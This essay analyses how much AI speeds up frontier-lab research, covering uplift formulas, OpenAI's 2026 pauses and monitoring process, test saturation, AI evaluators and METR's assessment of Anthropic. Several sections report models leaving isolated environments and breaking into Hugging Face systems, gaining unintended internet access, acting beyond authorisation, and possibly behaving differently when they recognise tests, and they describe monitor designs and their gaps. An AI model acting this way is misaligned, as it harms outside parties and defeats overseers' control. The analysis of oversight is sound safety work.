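Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and a researcher's other work, such as planning experiments. When $\sigma$ is 1, the uplift is $M^{\beta}$. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code means an uplift of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83.

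The table gives the results for other values of $\sigma$, and applies the same formulas to the later figure of 45.

| σ between coding and other work | Uplift from 8x code | Time spent coding | Uplift from 45x code | Time spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7x | 17% | 3.7x | 4% |
| 1 | 2.8x | 50% | 6.7x | 50% |
| 2 | 2.9x | 83% | 12.2x | 96% |

$\sigma$ hardly matters when researchers write eight times as much code, because two effects cancel out. If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up coding by a large factor (23 times at $\sigma=0.5$) to produce that much code. This leaves them much more time for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a speed-up of 4.8 times is enough.

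The effects cancel almost exactly when code has grown about 7.4-fold, so Kwa's estimate was robust partly by luck. At 45 times as much code, the uplift could be anything from 3.7 to 12.2. Anthropic could narrow this range by measuring how much time its researchers now spend coding, though time spent directing 20 agents while reading a paper would be hard to classify.

Kwa also lowered the estimate to allow for less valuable code. If AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than code that matters, the eightfold rise implies an uplift of roughly 2.3 to 2.7. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa settled on about 2.5. A colleague, Nate Rush, thought the amount of real code might have grown only 2.5-fold, which would lower the uplift to about 1.6 at $\sigma=1$. Rush also objected to relying so heavily on a single measure.

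But AI helps with more than coding. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days. If AI makes all work other than coding 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

The calculation assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps research most. Kwa doubts this, because writing code with AI is fun. The figure of 45 gives more reason for doubt. Kwa calculated that code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. The reported figure for the second quarter was 8 times. A further rise to 45 times in a single quarter looks more like a change in what people use code for, or in how Anthropic counts it, than a fivefold gain in useful work.

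### From faster researchers to faster research

Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt assumes that the speed of research is

$$R=L^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}$$

where $C$ is experiment compute and $L$ is researcher uplift, both measured relative to the starting point. An uplift of 4 means that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Four times as many employees would be worth less, because they would have to coordinate. It might also be worth less to do last week's tasks four times as fast, if many of those tasks were only there because AI made them easy. Greenblatt therefore complains that "4x" could mean very different things, and that Anthropic had not explained which one it meant.

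With the same compute, an uplift of 4 speeds up research by 2.14 times, and an uplift of 3.5 by about 2. This formula has a $\sigma$ of 1 between labour and compute, so enough labour can produce any speed. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the weights stay the same, the formula becomes

$$R=\frac{1}{0.55/L+0.45/C}$$

An uplift of 4 then gives only 1.70, and no amount of labour can exceed 1/0.45, or 2.22.

Greenblatt attributes about a third of overall progress to larger training runs, so overall progress speeds up less than research does. The last two columns account for this.

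| Researcher uplift | Research speed, σ = 1 | Research speed, σ = 0.5 | Overall progress, σ = 1 | Overall progress, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27x | 1.24x | 1.18x | 1.16x |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 1.66x | 1.49x | 1.44x | 1.33x |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 2.14x | 1.70x | 1.76x | 1.47x |
| 10 | 3.55x | 1.98x | 2.70x | 1.65x |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2.22x | No limit | 1.81x |

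Greenblatt guessed 1.55 in April, with low confidence, and thought well-informed Anthropic staff would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the true uplift had been 4, Greenblatt's median date for fully automated coding would have moved from four years away to 1.3 years away.

Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift was 4, the required uplift would be about 40, whereas Greenblatt's formula gives only about 5.3. With Greenblatt's other assumptions, a $\sigma$ of about 0.55 would produce Anthropic's figure. Anthropic did not publish its method, so it may have reached the figure in some other way, such as by assuming that the poll overstates the uplift.

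The choice of formula also affects how we interpret the summer's figures. At the middle value in the earlier table, 45 times as much code means an uplift of 6.7. Under Greenblatt's formula, that uplift makes research 2.85 times as fast, which contradicts Anthropic's statement that its research was not yet twice as fast. For research to be less than twice as fast, the uplift must be below about 3.5, so the 45-fold rise in code can have been worth at most a 12-fold rise in useful code. With $\sigma=0.5$ between labour and compute, an uplift of 6.7 makes research only 1.88 times as fast. Anthropic's figures would then be consistent even if every line of code was useful, because researchers would be waiting for chips.

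### Measuring which formula is right

Anthropic could not settle this just by measuring how much faster its research has become. If an uplift of 4 sped up research by 1.70 times, $\sigma$ might be 0.5, or it might be 1 with a labour weight of 0.38 instead of 0.55. Greenblatt considers labour weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those weights and $\sigma=1$, an uplift of 4 would speed up research by between 1.5 and 2.6 times, a wider range than the gap between the two formulas.

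A better test is whether extra chips become more valuable as researchers get faster. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling experiment compute always speeds up research by 37%. With an elasticity of $\sigma=0.5$, doubling it adds 29% when researchers have no AI help but 62% when their uplift is 4. A lab could check by giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets, an experiment proposed for the software intelligence explosion debate, and repeating this as its AI improves. If the benefit of extra compute keeps growing, the lower elasticity is more likely. The lab would need to measure progress by something like how much compute each team's discoveries save when training a large model, since counting experiments would favour the teams with more chips.

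It would also need a better estimate of uplift than a poll about output. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of the researchers. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the different meanings of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample. Epoch AI suggests surveying researchers about one kind of task at a time, which would show whether the gains extend beyond coding.

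The difference between the formulas matters less if compute grows along with uplift. Kwa considers a lab whose experiment compute grows eightfold over two years while its researcher uplift reaches about 3.5. Its research becomes 5.1 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula and 4.7 times as fast under the formula with $\sigma=0.5$. The formulas diverge when researcher uplift grows much more than the supply of chips, as in forecasts of a software intelligence explosion.

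## Model evaluation and release reviews

Researchers at an AI lab evaluate a model to learn whether a change improved it, and managers use evaluations to decide whether to let more people use it. The release decision usually needs stronger evidence, because wrongly accepting a change wastes some chip time, while wrongly releasing a model may harm people who never agreed to the risk. In 2026 OpenAI twice halted training on some of its strongest models because it was not confident that it could run them safely.

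### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July, while OpenAI was evaluating its models' cybersecurity skills, the models left their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table combines OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) with later statements and press reports.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused its strongest models on research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then cleared jobs one at a time |
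| By July 20 | Paused staff access to a model built for long tasks |
| By August 18 | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold |
| September 20 to October 1 | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models |
| September 28 | Delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 18 | Published a process in which models must pass a safety review before staff use and again before release |

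The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year, but the resulting delay may have been longer or shorter. Many jobs involving OpenAI's new Astra models were still waiting on August 18 to move to more secure systems, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that the largest run had no restart date. On the other hand, OpenAI kept some chips busy with smaller training runs, and a pause delays a model only if nothing else would have held it up. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

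Outsiders cannot check how much of the delay was due to safety. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) quotes online commenters who suspected that labs might start citing safety to explain disappointing training runs.

Monitoring also slows research continuously, because it uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. If a lab had a fixed number of chips and monitored everything it ran on them, it could do about 17% less research computing. Under Greenblatt's formula, which gives experiment compute an exponent of 0.45, research would slow by about 8%, or roughly a month's work each year. The actual slowdown is smaller because much research computing, such as pretraining, does not need this monitoring. Still, it recurs every year, so over time it could delay research more than the pauses did.

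### Which checks wait for people

OpenAI has automated most of its alarms. Under the August rules, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The human response was still the slowest stage on September 20, when an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitor detected the access within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the job was stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's systems now pause a job automatically if its model reaches the internet. Staff can also stop any research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

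The November process adds different checks at each stage. The table is based on reports in 日本時事新聞 and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

| Stage | Mostly automatic | Mostly waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Monitoring all activity; teams of models that try to break out of the test environment | Investigating alerts, repairing weaknesses, deciding when to resume |
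| Before and during staff use | Behaviour tests, some based on past coding sessions; filters for dangerous requests; checks on risky actions | Safety review of the model and its safeguards |
| Before release | More behaviour tests and simulated attacks | Another safety review, testing by outsiders, a second look at alerts from staff use |

An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the board oversees them.

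Faster alarms limit the harm a model can do, but they save little time. The two and a half hours on September 20 were only about 1% as long as the 11-day stop that followed, which OpenAI used to find the cause and add protection at two independent layers. To shorten pauses, a lab needs faster investigations and repairs, and a way to tell when the repairs are good enough. That is difficult to judge. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

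### When a release review also delays research

A lab can keep using a model for research while it decides whether to release it. Anthropic's August risk report describes an unreleased system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic intends to use Model 2 only internally.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases a model that has reached the "High" level of a dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. In August OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, so the safety requirements could delay training as well as release.

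Reviewing a model before staff can use it slows research less than stopping all research would. If a new model would make a lab's research 10% faster and a review keeps it from staff for 30 days, the lab loses about three days of progress. Stopping all research for those 30 days would lose ten times as much. The loss from a review grows as models become more useful to researchers. If the new model would double research speed, the same review would lose the lab a month of progress at the old speed.

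Fixing the problems a review finds can also take chips and researchers away from other work, such as developing the next model, if the fix requires more training. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

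Pausing training affects releases some time later. 刘 reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected new models soon after the August pause, but said the pause would delay later ones. Counting releases that autumn would therefore have missed part of the pause's effect.

OpenAI may make such reviews a routine part of training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make these documents full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. If writing and reviewing a document delayed each run by a week, a lab that did ten runs one after another would lose ten weeks. It would lose much less if staff could prepare each document during the previous run.

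The board's committee has also delayed models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally requested a delay. At many other times, it asked for information or more data before a final review.

### When tests stop showing improvement

A review is only as informative as its tests, and many tests have become too easy. A test saturates when models score so high that a better model can hardly improve on them. If one model passes 49 of 50 tasks and the next passes all 50, the second could be slightly better or much better.

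Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. This made the company less confident that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated by February, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The company relied on other evidence, including a staff survey that METR criticised, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A lab that has to decide before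 release cannot wait for such evidence.

Saturation makes it particularly hard to show that a model is safe. A low score on a hard test is good evidence that a model can't do dangerous work. If the model gets a perfect score on an easy test, the result no longer rules out that ability, though it doesn't prove it either. The lab then has to rely on weaker evidence, add safeguards that may be unnecessary, or build harder tests.

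Researchers also lose a way to tell whether their changes worked, and the remaining measures may disagree. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi calculates that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on one general index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The blogger attributes the difference to Anthropic building Model 2 for internal work and not giving it many general skills. If so, both results could be right, but neither would be enough on its own to judge the model.

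### Why harder tests take longer to build

The obvious way to make a test harder is to use longer tasks, but these take longer to write, run and compare with human work.

Writing a task takes longer because the author has to confirm that it is possible and anticipate more ways of solving it. As with the scorers used in training, the author also has to watch models attempt the task and fix any scoring errors. Five rounds of attempts would add ten hours if each attempt lasts two hours, or 15 days if each lasts three days.

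Running the test takes longer partly because one attempt is not enough. To distinguish a model that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50%, a lab needs about 390 attempts by each (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level). That is easy when an attempt takes a minute. But if each attempt used 3,000 GPU-hours, the limit in Epoch AI's InnovationEval, testing one model would occupy 10,000 chips for almost five days, making them unavailable for other experiments.

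The human comparison, called a baseline, is often the slowest part. To claim that a model can do a month of expert work, a lab needs to know that the work takes experts a month. The table assumes 50 tasks, three experts per task and a wage of $100 an hour.

| Length of each task | Expert hours | Cost | Shortest time to get the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 600 | $60,000 | Half a day |
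| 1 month (160 hours) | 24,000 | $2.4 million | 1 month |

A large lab can easily afford $2.4 million, but it will find it harder to spare 150 qualified people for a month, especially if they would otherwise be improving its models. Some will also give up or fail, and the lab will have to replace them.

Outside evaluators have even less time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests itself. In one of these, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. In the time available, METR could have run a week-long task only twice, with one chance to correct a mistake in the set-up.

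New tests may also saturate soon after they are ready. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every four months, and a lab starts building tests with tasks eight times as long as its current models can do. Models will be able to do those tasks in a year, so if the tests take six months to build, they will be useful for six months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the tests will saturate just as the lab finishes them.

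A lab can avoid some of this work. Tests without a maximum score, such as making training code run as fast as possible, take longer to saturate, but each covers only a narrow skill. Comparing new models with old ones needs no human baseline, but it doesn't show whether a model can replace a researcher. Labs can also learn what to test from everyday use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited staff use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. Tests built this way are more realistic, but the lab can build them only after people have used the model.

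### AI models as evaluators

AI could speed up much of this work. OpenAI expects models to soon drive most of its security work, including defending against other models, and argues that its safeguards will then improve along with the models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. Labs can also monitor AI agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable with people.

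The main objection to using AI evaluators is that they may share the faults of the models they check. Suppose AI-written work contains 1,000 mistakes and an AI checker finds 900. A second copy of the checker has nearly the same blind spots, so it might find only ten of the remaining 100, while a person who could spot just 30% of them would find 30.

A person would have to read all the work to find the mistakes that the AI checkers missed. People who had time to read only 1% of it would find, on average, less than one of those mistakes. Adding more AI checkers can therefore catch more mistakes than people would, even when the checkers share most of their faults.

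People are more useful for discovering what the checkers miss. A lab can have them inspect a random sample of AI-approved work and then improve the checkers. This works well for common mistakes, but rare ones require large samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once in a thousand items, people have to inspect about 3,000.

It also helps to use checks that fail in different ways. A program that times code does not share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. OpenAI's detectors use a model's internal activity, which may reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. A written judgement that a model is safe is less reliable, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. thezvi thinks this could undermine Anthropic's alignment tests more than the company acknowledges.

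Human oversight has serious gaps too. According to thezvi, models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and the company noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. AI reviewers can criticise the company that made them. When Anthropic had Claude review its risk assessment, Claude shared thezvi's worry that a company may end up training its models to do well on whatever it plans to measure. This is encouraging, but the problems Claude found don't show what it missed.

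AI can take over most evaluation where a computer measures the result, and most of the first reading elsewhere. The case for letting AI decide whether a model is safe enough to release is much weaker, because the same fault could affect both the model and the decision. People can stay in charge of that decision without much delay if AI has already organised the evidence, but they will take longer when evidence is missing, as it was for much of 2026.

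### Whether oversight keeps pace

Chan and colleagues propose measuring the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can grow even when people do more checking. If a lab makes 1,000 decisions a month that need checking and its staff check 800, the gap is 200. If AI then doubles the number of decisions and helps staff check 1,200, the gap grows to 800.

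Automating coding gives researchers more time to check AI's work, but they may spend that time making models more capable, which creates more to check. Faster progress also makes each decision to train the next model more consequential, because it could lead to a larger jump in ability.

The paper suggests that companies begin with measures that are fairly easy to collect:

- how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions
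- how researchers divide their time
- what AI systems have permission to do

Counting the times AI systems subvert the process takes more work, and looking back at how well oversight worked takes the most. The measures are more useful together. For example, rising AI involvement in important decisions might be harmless if defects are falling, but would be a serious concern if defects were rising too.

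Anthropic's September figures include measures of this kind and show how it divides its compute. The company also plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Its figures on how many agent transcripts the monitors flag and how many reach a person show how much checking takes place, but not how much the checks miss. Measuring that requires someone to go back through work that passed the checks, which is more laborious than any other measure on the list.

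## METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November 5, 2026, most figures on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research came from Anthropic itself. That day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks' work inside the company. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Because the assessment looks at how fast the models improve rather than how much code the staff write, it is the most direct test so far of whether slow stages have held back a whole lab.

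### What METR saw and what it could publish

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

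Anthropic also shared scores for models it had not released, and the dates when most of its employees got access to them. These dates matter because a model can speed up research inside a lab long before outsiders hear of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could describe only the kinds of evidence removed, such as estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument. But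 without it, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most here.

There are some reasons for caution about that judgement. METR depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that it could lose that access if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

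### How the index works

No single benchmark can track progress over two and a half years, because models go from failing nearly all of its tasks to passing nearly all of them. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

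The index uses item response theory, a method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In a common form of the method, a model of ability $C$ gets the following score on a benchmark of difficulty $D$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

The number $a$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The index can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. For example, it can compare an old model with the latest one if a model released between them shares one benchmark with the old model and a harder benchmark with the latest.

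Analysts look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it. The ratio of the two slopes is the change of pace.

This ratio depends on how far apart in difficulty the index places benchmarks. Suppose a lab's models take a year to get from 50% on one benchmark to 50% on a harder one, and then half a year to reach 50% on a third. Progress has become twice as fast if the two steps in difficulty are equally large, but the pace has not changed if the second step is half as large.

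Saturated benchmarks make the spacing harder to estimate. With $a=1$, gaining one point of ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark at its level. On a benchmark four points below its level, the same gain raises the score from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. Bot Mutiny reports that METR listed the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among its caveats.

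### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's judgement from all its evidence | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

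The main estimate means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not in the choice of models or the assumptions about difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects what the benchmarks alone can establish. METR's team did not unanimously agree that the pace of progress had doubled.

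METR offers possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025.

Another possibility is that the models made one large jump and then improved at closer to the old pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the scores fit a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's main trend rises by about 29 points a year, which puts the old trend at about 15. At 1.63 times the old pace, the models would gain about 25 points a year. A one-time jump of four points would raise the first year's gain to about 29, but the second year's gain would still be about 25.

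The unreleased models make a one-time jump, with no lasting change in pace, less likely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for such a jump. Anthropic's documents for two earlier models gave acceleration estimates of "at least 1.5" and about 1.7, and the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

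All these figures concern well-specified tasks with gradable answers. They are much weaker evidence of whether the models improved at open-ended work, which matters for choosing research directions and for the rest of the economy.

### What Anthropic had told the public in August

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with automated research, and read a private version of it. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from data in that version that one leading indicator corresponded to a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

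The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting the threshold currently requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and the increase to be plausibly due to AI automating research. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

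METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though they may have crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR had criticised the company's previous report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By October this had happened at Anthropic, whose pace had roughly doubled while people still did much of the work.

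### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.18. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6. If the true acceleration is only 1.4, the same share implies a factor of about 1.3.

The 80% figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. However, most of the evidence behind the 80% figure is redacted, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

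According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another, however, thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff reported being about 12 times as fast at their own work with the best internal model. That is three times the figure in Anthropic's March poll, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

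New training methods can also speed up progress without help from AI systems. Epoch AI found that, on three of the four measures it examined, models trained to reason before answering made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A similar change in training methods in late 2025 could have raised Anthropic's scores whether people or AI wrote the code. This explanation would be easier to rule out if Anthropic had published its estimates of algorithmic progress.

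### What METR found about bottlenecks

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The assessment gives no acceleration figures for individual stages of model training. The table collects the public evidence.

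| Stage | Public evidence from the assessment |
|---|---|
| Coding | Ideas that took a day or two to implement now take much less; one researcher no longer considers code a bottleneck |
| Choosing experiments | Staff try more ideas at once; one researcher names ideas as a current limit |
| Running experiments | METR expects no significant shortage of experiment compute within twelve months; the same researcher names compute as a current limit |
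| Large training runs | Progress sped up although growth in training compute did not |
| Evaluation | Benchmarks are increasingly saturated |
| Work across stages | AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, but staff see "signs of life" |

The researcher in the table described the team as "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". The remark appears in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article by an AI model about a critic's reply to METR. Another researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work.

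Anthropic now seems to be limited mainly by ideas and compute rather than code. METR found that this limit will probably not stop progress from getting faster within a year. The remark about compute is consistent with this finding if the limit rises quickly enough.

Anthropic had also described human code review as a bottleneck in June. But its models improved about twice as fast over the whole year, so either the automated reviewer eased the bottleneck or slow review mainly delayed less important code. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

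### Tadepalli's objection about experiment compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but a lab also uses chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips for this testing. If Anthropic did so, AI itself could account for less than half of the acceleration.

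The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the speed of research is $L^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labour and $C$ is experiment compute. The value of one more unit of compute is then proportional to

$$\left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{0.55}$$

If AI doubles $L$, extra compute becomes 1.46 times as valuable. If the price of compute stays the same, the lab should double $C$ too, which restores the original ratio $L/C$. Research then goes twice as fast, with more productive labour multiplying the speed by 1.46 and extra compute by 1.37. On a log scale, where the two contributions add, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

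Barlark reports that Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR estimates is due to AI. The 55% share comes to 44 percentage points, and the other 36 points go to compute. The remaining 20% comes from causes outside the model.

Tadepalli concedes that compute probably gets more expensive as a lab adds more of it, because the lab has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. The lab then adds less compute, so AI deserves a larger share of the credit. For that share to reach 80%, the cost of an extra unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold every time the lab doubled its research compute. If labour and compute are complements, as the staff remarks suggest, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold.

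Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would be 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, and finds that hard to believe of a company that constantly thinks about how to use its compute. A weight of 90% on labour and 10% on compute would also bring AI's share closer to METR's figure, raising it from 44% to 72%. But Epoch AI estimates labs spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests labour's weight is below 55%.

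I am less sure than Tadepalli that Anthropic could add enough chips. If its research on algorithms became 2.5 times as fast, a full adjustment would require 2.5 times as many research chips as the old growth trend would have provided. Kwa (2026) put growth in compute at about threefold a year, so research compute would have had to grow 7.5-fold in a year. Anthropic could not have achieved this just by moving chips. Research and training already took about 60% of its compute spending in 2025, so taking every chip away from customers would have given researchers only about 1.7 times as many.

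A smaller adjustment is more plausible. If researchers got 1.5 times as many chips as they would have under the old trend, compute would account for about a fifth of the 2.5-fold gain. AI would still account for most of it, though less than METR's 80% once other causes are included.

METR may also have counted the effect of extra compute as an effect of AI, which is Tadepalli's most charitable reading of the report. On this reading, AI caused the gain from compute too, because without AI Anthropic would not have had enough ideas and code to make the extra chips worth buying. But anyone asking whether a limit on research chips would slow Anthropic down needs to know the two effects separately. Tadepalli thinks the result strengthens the case for such limits.

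### Cotra's estimate and extrapolation

Cotra starts from the same doubling and concludes that Anthropic's researchers must have become much more than twice as fast, because better algorithms are only one source of progress and researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms.

If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, and algorithms used to provide a share $s$ of overall progress, they must now improve $1+1/s$ times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. This is 3 times as fast if $s$ is a half, and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute about equal weight in research, so if experiment compute also stays on its old trend, researcher uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. The table applies both steps to other amounts of acceleration, with $s$ between a half and two thirds.

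| Overall pace due to AI | Improvement of algorithms | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.6–1.8x | 2.6–3.2x |
| 1.72x (80% of METR's main estimate) | 2.1–2.4x | 4.3–6x |
| 2x | 2.5–3x | 6.3–9x |
| 3x | 4–5x | 16–25x |

Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a speed-up in algorithms of 2 to 3, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Since the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, AI's help has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate of the current uplift to about 10, with a lot of uncertainty.

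The staff polls average 12, which agrees surprisingly well with this. But people in METR's own trials overestimated how much AI helped, and an informal poll could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The agreement would also disappear if Tadepalli were right about compute. When labour and experiment compute both increase by the same factor, research speeds up by that factor, so the required uplift doesn't have to be squared. An uplift of 2.5 to 3 would then be enough to double overall progress at the start.

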